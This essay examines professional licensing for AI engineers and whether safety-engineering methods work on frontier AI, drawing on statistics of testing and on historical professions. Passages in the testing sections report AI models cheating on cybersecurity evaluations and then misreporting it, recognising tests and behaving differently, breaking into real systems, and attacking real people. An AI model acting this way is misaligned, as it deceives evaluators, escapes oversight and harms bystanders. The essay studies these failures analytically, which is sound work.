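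Now suppose every engineer belongs to a profession whose code forbids building the tool, and the others all obey it. The employer can't find a replacement, so it gains nothing by firing an engineer who refuses. Refusing is worth 10 points, because the engineer keeps the job and the harm never happens. Building the tool now also puts the engineer's licence at risk. If losing a licence is worth −40 points and one offender in four loses it, the expected penalty is 10 points, so building the tool is worth −12.

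Finally, suppose 5% of engineers work abroad or are otherwise not bound by the code, and would accept the job. The employer needs only one. If it approaches 20 engineers at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Refusing is then worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 12, or about −4.

| Situation | Value of building the tool | Value of refusing | Chance that someone else builds it after a refusal |
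|---|---|---|---|
| No binding code | −2 | −12 | 100% |
| One code binds everyone | −12 | 10 | 0% |
| 5% work outside the code | −12 | −4 | 64% |

In the last case, the penalty still leads the licensed engineer to refuse, but someone else usually builds the tool, so job applicants get little protection. The code is more effective when few people can do the work. If the employer had only three candidates instead of 20, the chance of finding a replacement would fall to about 14%. A code might therefore be effective for the hardest parts of training a frontier model but fail for a hiring tool that thousands of people could build.

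Disagreement within the profession could weaken the code in the same way. Mittelstadt points out that people who all promise fairness may mean incompatible things by it. Sharma's standard of care would protect respectable minority opinions, so an employer might replace the engineer who refused with a licensed one who held such an opinion. For the game to have the outcome Strümke and colleagues hope for, the code would have to forbid the worst practices in definite terms.

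Strümke and colleagues would require a licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI and have national organisations keep registers of developers. They concede that professional codes might achieve less than they expect and that companies also need legal regulation. A company that alone pays for ethical development may lose business to its rivals. Strümke and colleagues think this problem would disappear if no company could find developers willing to do the unethical work, but that requires a code with very few gaps.

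### Reserving the signature

A government could close some of those gaps by controlling who approves an AI system instead of who works on it. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) takes this approach and expands on the "AI Architect" role proposed in 2020. The law would reserve the title for licence holders and require an AI Architect to approve certain systems during development and deployment, and after substantial changes. Other programmers would not need a licence. An employer could still have a discriminatory hiring tool written abroad, but an AI Architect would have to approve it before anyone used it domestically.

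The AI Architect would check the data and explain the system's decisions to the people they affect. The Architect would be personally responsible for the accuracy of these explanations, because a company could otherwise alter them to suit itself, for instance to hide the real reason a bank refused a loan. Architects would have to put their duties to the public before their duties to their employer, as in-house solicitors must, and the law would protect them from dismissal for doing so.

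An Architect who fell short could face both disciplinary action and a lawsuit. Some professional regulators in the EU must already tell their counterparts in other member states when they restrict someone's practice. Applying the same rule to Architects would make it harder for an offender to start again in another member state. Architects would also have to carry insurance, so that an injured person's compensation would not depend on the Architect's savings. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions require insurance, and that all 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights, all of which AI can threaten. Governments could start by requiring an Architect for the AI they buy.

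### Who would need a licence

A law that licensed all AI engineers would have to define them. Sharma thinks training a model must count as AI engineering but is less sure about compiling the data or testing the model, and would leave the details to the licensing body. In the Law Gazette in late 2023, the barrister Jacob Turner and the AI policy professional Tristan Goodman proposed a simpler test that would cover anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business". They borrowed the idea from British financial regulation, which covers people based on what they do rather than their job titles. Their test would include a salaried researcher at a nonprofit but not an unpaid volunteer whose open-source model a company later sold.

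In Canada, every province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, but they regulate the work differently. Engineers Canada, which represents the regulators, has had similar trouble separating software engineering from ordinary software development. The AI Architect proposal avoids much of this difficulty, because lawmakers would only have to specify which systems need a signature and who may sign.

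A required signature would also help when AI systems write most of the code. A law that licensed only the people who write code would cover little of the work in that case. An employer could use an AI agent, which has no licence to lose, to replace an engineer who refused, and the refusal would again change nothing. If a signature were required, the agent could not provide it, and under the rule from the Hyatt case, the person who approved the product would answer for the agent's work too. Sharma notes that malpractice law already deals with teams that include people outside the profession.

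A person can examine only so much code in a day, and an engineer who approved far more than that would be taking the blame for work that nobody had checked. The profession's guidelines would have to specify what the engineer must examine personally, what can be left to automated tests, and when to withhold approval because there was too little time for review.

Even a careful engineer may have no say in the decisions that matter most, such as what to build and when to release it. Mittelstadt warns that professional codes draw attention to unethical individuals and away from the organisations and business models behind them. Because many people contribute to an AI system, investigators can rarely trace a fault to one of them, and a licensed engineer could become a scapegoat.

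Sharma replies that a hospital's managers set its budget but can't make cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. An engineer could likewise tell executives that a release date left no time for the required checks, and a company that insisted on the date would also risk being sued. This argument is persuasive where the profession has a clear rule, but less so for decisions such as whether to train a much more powerful model, for which there might be no definite guideline.

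NiFhaolain and colleagues add that corporations exist partly to shield people from personal liability, so rules for companies alone may leave nobody personally answerable. They do not want to excuse the companies, and Turner and Goodman would regulate both companies and individuals, as Britain does in finance. Regulating both is the best protection against scapegoating, since a company that pressed an engineer to sign would also face penalties. The law would also have to ensure that the engineer who signs is senior enough to delay a release. Otherwise a company could give the job to someone junior who would find it hard to refuse.

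## Whether the methods of safety engineering work on frontier AI

An engineer who signs off on an AI system needs a way to tell whether it is safe. If the methods that engineers use on aircraft and reactors also work on frontier models, existing safety engineers could take on the work after some retraining. If those methods don't work, someone has to develop a new body of knowledge, and the people who master it will have a better claim to be a separate profession.

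### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues, the York safety engineers, distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety work. Downstream work means assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream work means assessing what a model can do before anyone knows how it will be used, for instance whether it could help someone make a bomb or could evade human control. Safety engineers have traditionally worked downstream, while AI companies' safety frameworks are largely upstream.

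Downstream work depends on understanding causes, which lets an engineer trace an overdose to a stuck valve and predict what a second valve would prevent. McDermid and colleagues knew of nobody who had proposed an equivalent science for upstream work. To start a discussion, they suggested it might consist of measuring a model's capabilities and using the results to shape the next version. This is roughly what AI companies do, but it doesn't explain why a model fails. Suppose testers get bomb-making instructions out of a model in 12 of 100 attempts. Retraining may reduce that to 2, but if the testers don't know why the 12 attempts worked, they can't predict how the model will respond to a kind of request they haven't tried.

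The car standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a component whose final use is unknown as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a carmaker might fit motors to all four wheels or only at the rear, and the engineers have to analyse every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

They still see ways to combine the two kinds of work. AI researchers have identified general ways models fail, such as distributional shift, when the conditions of use differ from the training data. Safety engineers could use these as prompts. In HAZOP, a method of hazard analysis from the chemical industry, a team takes each flow in a plant and asks what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, too great or of the wrong substance. A team working on a self-driving car could ask about distributional shift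 in the same way. If the car moves from France to Germany, engineers can find out whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car detects them at the same distance.

Engineers can also offer AI companies useful concepts, such as "particular risk", a failure with effects far beyond its source. For example, an aircraft engine that bursts can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues think that the dangerous capabilities in Google DeepMind's safety framework resemble particular risks more than hazards. The framework listed autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research, and they point out that the last could be a common cause of the other three. If so, a company that assessed the four separately would underestimate the total risk.

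However, engineers do most classical hazard analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues call intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They suggest using AI itself to search for failures, but acknowledge that this is a research programme. It supports absorbing AI safety into safety engineering for applications of AI, where engineers know the setting. The study of the models would remain a separate subject that supplies engineers with knowledge they can't produce themselves.

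### Trials of hazard analysis on AI

Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues carried out some of the first direct tests of whether the methods transfer. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), they interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry about how they managed social and ethical risks, then collected their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. Rismani and colleagues found that current practice was disjointed and inconsistent, and concluded that the two methods could give it a suitable structure. They also expected that such methods would be difficult to fit into an industry that works so fast. First reactions are weak evidence, though, because people may initially like a method that they would drop after a month.

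A second study that year, *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. It examined how training data was prepared and how the image model was combined with other models and used. Both methods revealed technical hazards as well as social and ethical ones, which engineers had not designed the methods to find. Many of the hazards came from interactions, for example between development teams or between the product and its user. Rismani and colleagues found the approach especially valuable when the analyst knows little about the model.

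This is encouraging for safety engineers, but the analysis worked because it examined everything around the model. It did not explain the model's own behaviour, which is a limit of their methods. A case study can show that a method finds hazards, but not that a sensible team would have missed them without it.

Simon Mylius tried STPA on frontier AI in 2025, using a published safety argument about an AI agent that works inside an AI company. He found that STPA could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis might overlook, and recommended it as a complement to existing model tests. The example suited the method because an agent inside a company has known computers, permissions and supervisors, so the analyst can draw the control structure that STPA requires.

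Evaluators have moved towards similar settings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. METR's June progress report (2026) sorted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Safety engineers would recognise most of this as downstream work, even though the people doing it come from the upstream community.

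### Eight steps for an autopilot

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three ways AI assurance could fail. It could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby specialize in the assurance of critical systems, and both were writing about AI more than 35 years ago.

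They compare AI companies' practice with the process that engineers follow for a critical system such as an aircraft's autopilot, which they simplify into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the people involved.
2. State what the autopilot must do, such as keep the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.
3. Search for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
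4. Set safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safety measures themselves create.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Put the evidence into an assurance case, which helps someone decide whether the aircraft may enter service.

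A safety engineer working on a frontier model today would have trouble at every step. Steps 1 to 5 depend on knowing how people will use the system, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not know. Steps 6 and 7 depend on understanding how the system works, and nobody understands a large trained model well enough for that. Step 8 can be no better than the steps before it.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident in a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7. Investigators have traced the accidents to step 5 and the steps it checks, where engineers decide what could go wrong and what the system must never do. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. AI companies put most of their effort into testing the finished model, so they may be neglecting the work that has proved hardest in aviation. This supports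 safety engineers' claim that they have something to teach, even if they can't yet apply the whole process.

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By that principle, a regulator could certify a hospital triage system that contains a language model, but could not certify the model itself as safe. Evaluators who assess models before release are trying to judge software apart from a specific use, which aviation regulators decline to do. The evaluators have a reason to try, because a model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any setting.

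Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing some representative uses of a model and taking each through all eight steps. They would also surround the model with guards, simpler devices that check its output and that engineers can verify thoroughly. Nuclear reactor operators similarly keep a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, within safe limits rather than tracking every event in the core. A protection system acts if a measurement goes outside its limits.

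A guard works well when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model recommends drug doses, a short program can reject any dose above the maximum. No short program can decide whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner, so companies use another AI model as the guard, and engineers can't thoroughly verify that model either. Guards therefore work well for narrow uses of frontier models but badly for open-ended chatbots.

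Some of the criticism is out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government frameworks they examined relied on weak methods such as red-teaming and omitted guards and layered defences. Anthropic has since published long risk reports that set out threats, claims and safeguards. But Bloomfield and Rushby's main complaint, that AI evaluation has no theory for getting "from something measured to something useful", still applies. Anthropic has made a similar point, warning that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it and that results can change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail people who need help.

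### How many tests are enough

Safety engineers often work with very low target rates of failure, such as one in a million operations. A simple calculation shows how much testing that would take. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

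(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

A model that caused harm once in a million conversations would do so 1,000 times a day if it had a billion conversations a day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. For the most critical aircraft systems, engineers aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on their understanding of the design, but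 AI developers lack that understanding of their models.

Three million trials are much easier to run on a frontier AI model than on an aircraft. If each trial took a minute, 10,000 copies of a model could finish in five hours. But current models fail often, testers may not notice the failures, and the trials may not represent real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tasks each and counted how often they broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The lowest rate is 78,000 times one in a million. Most cheating in a test harms nobody, so these are not accident rates. But even 475 clean runs would have shown little, because the 95% upper bound on the cheating rate would still be 3/475, or about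 1 in 160.

The true rates may be higher, since AISI used an AI monitor that could have missed some cases. Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, a clean record in *n* trials gives a bound of 6/*n*, not 3/*n*. Asking the models doesn't help much, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when questioned, they said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

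Deciding which trials to count can affect a failure rate more than any of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had put them online. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have gone online, a rate of 1 in 47,000. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that the scan had left out. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

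The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, though the models behaved no better. Most of the extra transcripts probably gave them no opportunity to break into anything. To estimate how often a model attacks real systems when it can, an engineer would use a figure close to the first. Safety engineers are used to defining the conditions of exposure before they calculate a rate, and this part of their training applies to AI almost unchanged.

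### When a model suspects a test

The rule of three assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it would in use, which is doubtful for models that can detect tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and testers run three million trials without a failure. If the model detects the test in 96% of them, only 120,000 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is then 3/120,000, or 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times weaker than the one in a million the testers thought they had. They would need 75 million trials to restore that bound. If the model detected every test, no number of trials would give a bound on its failure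 rate in real use.

This is the worst case, and the 96% figure doesn't establish it. A model may suspect a test without changing what it does. It may also suspect a test just as often when it is working for real customers, in which case its suspicion would not make the trials unrepresentative. Testers would need to find out whether the model can tell tests from real use, by comparing both its suspicion and its behaviour in the two settings.

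Models also make the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at AISI in July, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. It planned to reach them through software they relied on. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

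It would be a mistake to excuse bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model had recognised that nobody would be hurt. The July incident shows why, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. A failed test is therefore still informative, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a machine that can't recognise tests.

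This is the strongest evidence for a new body of knowledge. Engineers have dealt with cheating on inspections before, as when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could find out what it did. Finding similar behaviour that a model picked up in training requires interpretability research or tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, and traditional safety engineering has no substitute for either.

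### Three safeguards that fail together

If engineers can't make one component reliable enough, they put several safeguards around it. An AI company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that blocks suspicious questions, and have another model check the answers. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

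1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three at once. The probability of that cause is 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that the three fail together for separate reasons is less than one in a million, so it barely affects the total. The system is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to fail than the first calculation suggested.

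This is a common cause failure, like the power fault that disabled both the pump's motor control and its alarm. Adding more safeguards helps little if the same cause defeats them too, as the table shows.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that three safeguards all fail | Chance that four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
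| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Many possible causes could make several AI safeguards fail at once. McDermid and colleagues point out that two supposedly different models are likely to share limitations if developers trained them on the same data. They are especially doubtful about safety arguments that rely on one AI system's assessment of another, which they think are the kind most exposed to common-cause failures. Some AI researchers had proposed these as the strongest kind of argument for very capable models. According to AISI, using one frontier AI agent to monitor another is already typical.

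Attackers make common failures more likely because they look for common causes, such as the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6. A storm would disable every pump in a hospital only by chance, whereas a determined user will keep trying prompts until something defeats all the safeguards. Tests with ordinary requests could therefore greatly underestimate the share of common failures under hostile ones.

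Common causes can also lie outside the models. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in such tests. This made the tests more dependent on isolation from the internet, which failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby have no doubt that diverse safeguards make a system more reliable, but they say that engineers can't assume the safeguards fail independently and that the gain in reliability is very hard to quantify. A company could at least measure how often all its safeguards fail on the same attack, by testing each one separately against the same set of attacks. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 attacks without a joint failure to put the rate below 1 in 1,000, and it would have to repeat the test as attackers learned. Engineers supplied the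 central idea, and AI companies badly need it. But designing the attacks and deciding whether two models are really different requires knowledge of machine learning, so neither group could do this work alone.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is close to a safety case for frontier AI. The part on misalignment contains eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. The report mostly expresses likelihood in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", whereas a reactor designer would try to give numbers.

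Anthropic claims that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. It supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. These are sensible kinds of evidence, but if models recognise tests, both the current results and the good record of earlier models become less convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

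Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training.

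Engineers like arguments of this form. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. That physical limit won't change, whereas AI models become more capable every few months. Evaluators also have to estimate a model's abilities by testing it, and some of those abilities may be hidden. So this finding favours the evaluators, whose methods produced most of the reassurance, but it supports a claim of safety only while the models remain limited.

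Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which supports the view that AI safety needs a new body of knowledge. A company can use hazard analysis to work out what a misaligned model might do and which safeguards would limit the damage, but not to find out whether the model is misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A safety engineer would check a smoke alarm for the same problem by testing it with smoke. The equivalent test for AI would be to deliberately build misaligned models and check whether the company's methods caught them, which would require AI research skills as well as an engineer's approach to testing.

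Giving reviewers more access does not settle every disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published in November, the reviewers saw extensive private data as well as the internal report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set. Engineers also argue about whether a system has met its limits, but they usually agree on how to measure this.

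In the October review, METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public version. This finding is the clearest support for the safety engineers' position. Gaps in monitoring are a familiar problem in chemical plants and hospitals, and a safety engineer could start looking for them without a theory of how language models work.

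## How other dangerous technologies organised their safety work

In the United States in the twentieth century, radiation, ballistic missiles, chemical plants and nuclear power stations each posed hazards that engineers and scientists could not handle with their existing methods. Radiation safety became a new profession. The missile programme produced a new specialism with its own society but no examination. Chemical engineers kept responsibility for the safety of chemical plants, and the companies that ran nuclear power stations set up a body through which they inspected one another. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes how rigorous safety work in these industries mostly began after the Second World War and developed into very different approaches.

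### Radiation and the first health physicists

Doctors suspected that radiation was dangerous for about half a century before anyone made a profession of protecting people from it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and in April 1899 the British Roentgen Society set up a committee to collect evidence of harm. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) reports that the committee had little reliable data and that many people still insisted X-rays were harmless. In 1915 the London radiologist Cecil Lyster persuaded fellow radiologists to call for strict rules to protect X-ray operators. American radiologists formed a standing committee on protection in 1920. But hardly anyone worked on radiation protection even half time, so nobody saw a need for a professional body.

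The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, brought much larger quantities and new kinds of radioactive material. In 1942 eight people at the University of Chicago formed the first unit that worked only on radiation protection. Their leader, Ernest Wollan, had studied cosmic rays, and most of the others were physicists too, which is partly why the field was named "health physics". The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* gives secrecy as the other reason.

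People from other subjects joined later. Dade Moeller, a former chairman of the profession's certifying board, reported in *History of the American Board of Health Physics* (1972) that about 37% of candidates in the first decade of examinations had a first degree in physics or mathematics, 21% in chemistry, 18% in engineering and 7% in biology. So the profession became interdisciplinary by recruiting widely into a subject that physicists had already shaped.

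From 1944 the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gave young scientists formal training in radiation protection. Elda Anderson, who took charge of the training in 1949, wanted health physicists to have their own profession and to stay in touch as they dispersed. Anderson's former student Saul Harris proposed a society in a letter to the magazine *Nucleonics* in November 1952. The magazine's editors saw no need for one, and neither did the executive secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association, whose members worked on occupational health. The secretary replied that radiation protection was "simply a new emphasized phase" of that subject. Some safety engineers now make much the same argument about AI.

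In June 1955 Ohio State University hosted the first scientific conference devoted to health physics. Participants received a leaflet with ten options, including joining one of four existing organisations. They voted 180 to 15 to form their own society. A committee then spent nearly two years considering whether the new Health Physics Society should affiliate with the industrial hygienists, the nuclear engineers or another group. Most of the organisations it approached were willing, but the committee recommended independence. Kathren and Tarr think the founders wanted a professional identity, perhaps because other scientists had snubbed some of them as semi-professional.

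The founders also wanted a credential, and this became more urgent because the federal civil service classified health physicists as specialised industrial hygienists. The Society approved a plan for certification in November 1958 and formally established the American Board of Health Physics on October 29, 1959. Fifteen candidates took the first written examination in June 1960. They scored 58.7% on average, and the board certified 13.

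A new profession has no certified members who can decide what an examination should require. The health physics board therefore chose 100 people already regarded as competent, studied their education and experience, and used these to set minimum requirements. It then offered them certificates without an examination, and Moeller reports that 80 accepted. Many health physicists objected to the plan's methods or speed, some strongly. An AI safety board could start the same way, but it would have more trouble choosing the first 100. Health physicists mostly agreed on what their work was, whereas a list of leading AI safety researchers would depend on whether the people compiling it cared more about bias or loss of control.

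By 1970 a candidate normally needed a science degree and six years of responsible experience, and the examination drew on 20 subjects, from radiation biology to waste disposal. The board had certified 542 people by the end of that year. The certificate remained voluntary, but several state health departments required the directors of their radiation programmes to hold it. Two national standards bodies also cited certified health physicists as an example of "qualified experts".

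The federal government had also paid for much of the profession's training. More than 60% of examination candidates had spent at least a year in graduate school, and almost 65% of those had federal support, such as a fellowship from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme after the war. All but two of the Society's first 13 permanent officers and directors came from the AEC or from projects and laboratories it sponsored.

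This dependence affected what health physicists knew. Only 2% of applicants for certification worked in hospitals, and X-ray safety ranked 17th of the 20 exam subjects by average grade. The new profession was therefore weak on X-rays, the hazard that had worried doctors in 1899. If AI safety professionals trained mainly at frontier AI companies, they might likewise know little about the software that hospitals and employers use.

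Health physics is the closest precedent for a new interdisciplinary profession of AI safety. Its members came from several fields, learned the work on the job or in fellowships, and relied on a few sources of funding. They also argued about the name. In 1956 one of them, Jack Healy, called "health physics" a "poor description of the work", according to the Health Physics Society's news archive.

But health physicists could measure the hazard, an advantage that AI safety researchers lack. Three of the eight sessions at the 1955 conference dealt with dosimetry, the measurement of how much radiation a person absorbs. A health physicist who moved from a reactor to a hospital could keep using the same units. No single unit measures the harm from both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps someone make a weapon. The AEC also funded, trained and employed many early health physicists, and no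 government agency has a similar role in AI.

### Missiles and the Air Force's specification

Aircraft designers long worked by trial and error, a practice known as "fly-fix-fly". They flew an aircraft until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. This worked best with low, slow aircraft. *The History of System Safety* explains that it would not work for nuclear weapons or space travel, which had to be safe the first time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made a similar point about superintelligent AI.

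The US Air Force's early long-range missiles, Atlas and Titan, used liquid fuel and often failed catastrophically. Investigators found operating and management errors as well as design flaws, according to *The Evolution of System Safety* (2025). Leveson attributes part of the trouble to how the first missile projects assigned responsibility. Every designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety, which was normal at the time, but nobody had the specific job of examining the whole missile, so problems where parts of the system met went unnoticed until it was too late. This counts against Russell's hope that AI safety can simply become part of every AI researcher's ordinary work.

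Reliability engineers could make each part of a missile less likely to fail, but the missile could still explode if a crew opened two working valves in the wrong order. In April 1962 the Air Force published a specification for system safety engineering in its ballistic missile programme. The first edition of the broader military standard, MIL-STD-882, followed on July 15, 1969, according to the catalogue entry in Document Center's *MIL-STD-882*. The standard gives contractors a general method for identifying, classifying and reducing hazards, so a company that wanted the contract needed people who could do this.

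The specialists had meanwhile formed what is now the International System Safety Society, whose own history gives two founding dates. The introduction gives 1962, but according to the detailed account, Roger Lockwood of the University of Southern California founded it as the Aerospace System Safety Society on December 1, 1963. The later date is more likely, because the Society's list of presidents begins in 1963 and its newsletter in January 1964.

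The Society's founders were managers, scientists and engineers from the big aerospace programmes who felt that existing professional societies were not receptive to their ideas. The Society's history doesn't name those societies. System safety departed from the ideas of reliability engineering, but the history doesn't mention a formal split between the two groups. The second president was an Air Force major and the third worked for the missile maker Douglas, so the Air Force and its contractors belonged to the same society from the start.

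The Society's history covers its journal, logo and 1967 change of name, but mentions no examination or certificate. System safety became a recognisable occupation, although its practitioners did not control who could enter it. The Air Force required the work, and employers decided who was able to do it.

AI developers have a similar technical problem, because many of the dangers come from how a model, its tools and its users interact. But the Air Force specified the missiles, paid for them and could refuse delivery, whereas no single customer can dictate terms to a company that sells a chatbot to the public. Governments do buy AI systems, however, and could require safety work in those contracts without first passing a law or creating a profession. NiFhaolain and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that governments begin by requiring an AI Architect for their own purchases.

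### Chemical plants after Bhopal

Chemical companies knew about explosions and toxic leaks long before they organised to prevent them. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) had held an annual symposium on the safety of ammonia plants since 1955 and another on loss prevention since 1967. But according to Scott Berger, a former director of AIChE's safety centre, in AIChE's *Center for Chemical Process Safety Marks 30 Years* (2015), most companies thought of safety mainly as preventing personal injuries. They dealt less consistently with process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from the chemical process.

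On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released an estimated 28 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, after water got into a storage tank. *Keeping Bhopal Relevant for the Next Generation of Engineers* (Petruzzelli, 2024) puts the immediate death toll at around 5,000 and the long-term toll at 20,000 or more. In February 1985, leaders of several chemical companies asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) to start a major effort on process safety. AIChE approved the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in March.

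The companies turned to chemical engineers because preventing accidents such as a tank explosion requires knowing how much heat a reaction gives off, how fast the cooling system can remove it, and what happens if water gets in. A safety officer, by contrast, can make workers wear goggles without knowing much chemistry. Berger wrote that process safety needed "much more of a chemical engineering focus" than personnel safety did.

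CCPS published its first book, a guide to methods for finding hazards, before the end of 1985. Its members are companies, and it started with 39 of them. By its fortieth anniversary, more than 280 organisations took part, according to AIChE's *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety* (2025). In 1992, CCPS began supplying universities with safety lectures for their existing courses, since many chemical engineering departments taught nothing on the subject.

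These lectures were optional, and the degree requirements changed only after another accident. On December 19, 2007, an explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four employees and injured 32 people, most of them at nearby businesses. T2's staff had designed a process for making a petrol additive without recognising all its hazards. One had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering, but the staff had little or no experience with reactive chemicals. In 2009 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that students learn about reactive hazards. AIChE proposed a broader requirement covering all process hazards. ABET, which accredits engineering degrees, approved the broader requirement in October 2011 (CSB, 2012).

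Since autumn 2012, every chemical engineering programme accredited by ABET has had to teach the design and control of processes "including the hazards associated with these processes", according to AIChE's *Student Handbook for Process Safety*. By adding a few words to its criteria, ABET ensured that all future graduates of these programmes would be taught about these hazards. The quoted words also appear in ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria* (2025).

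A personal credential in process safety came last. In May 2016, 31 years after it was founded, CCPS introduced a voluntary certificate for people who pass an online examination (CCPS 2016). Applicants need a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and five years' experience, or another degree and ten years' experience. Chemical engineers already had a respected qualification, so they had less need than health physicists for a separate one.

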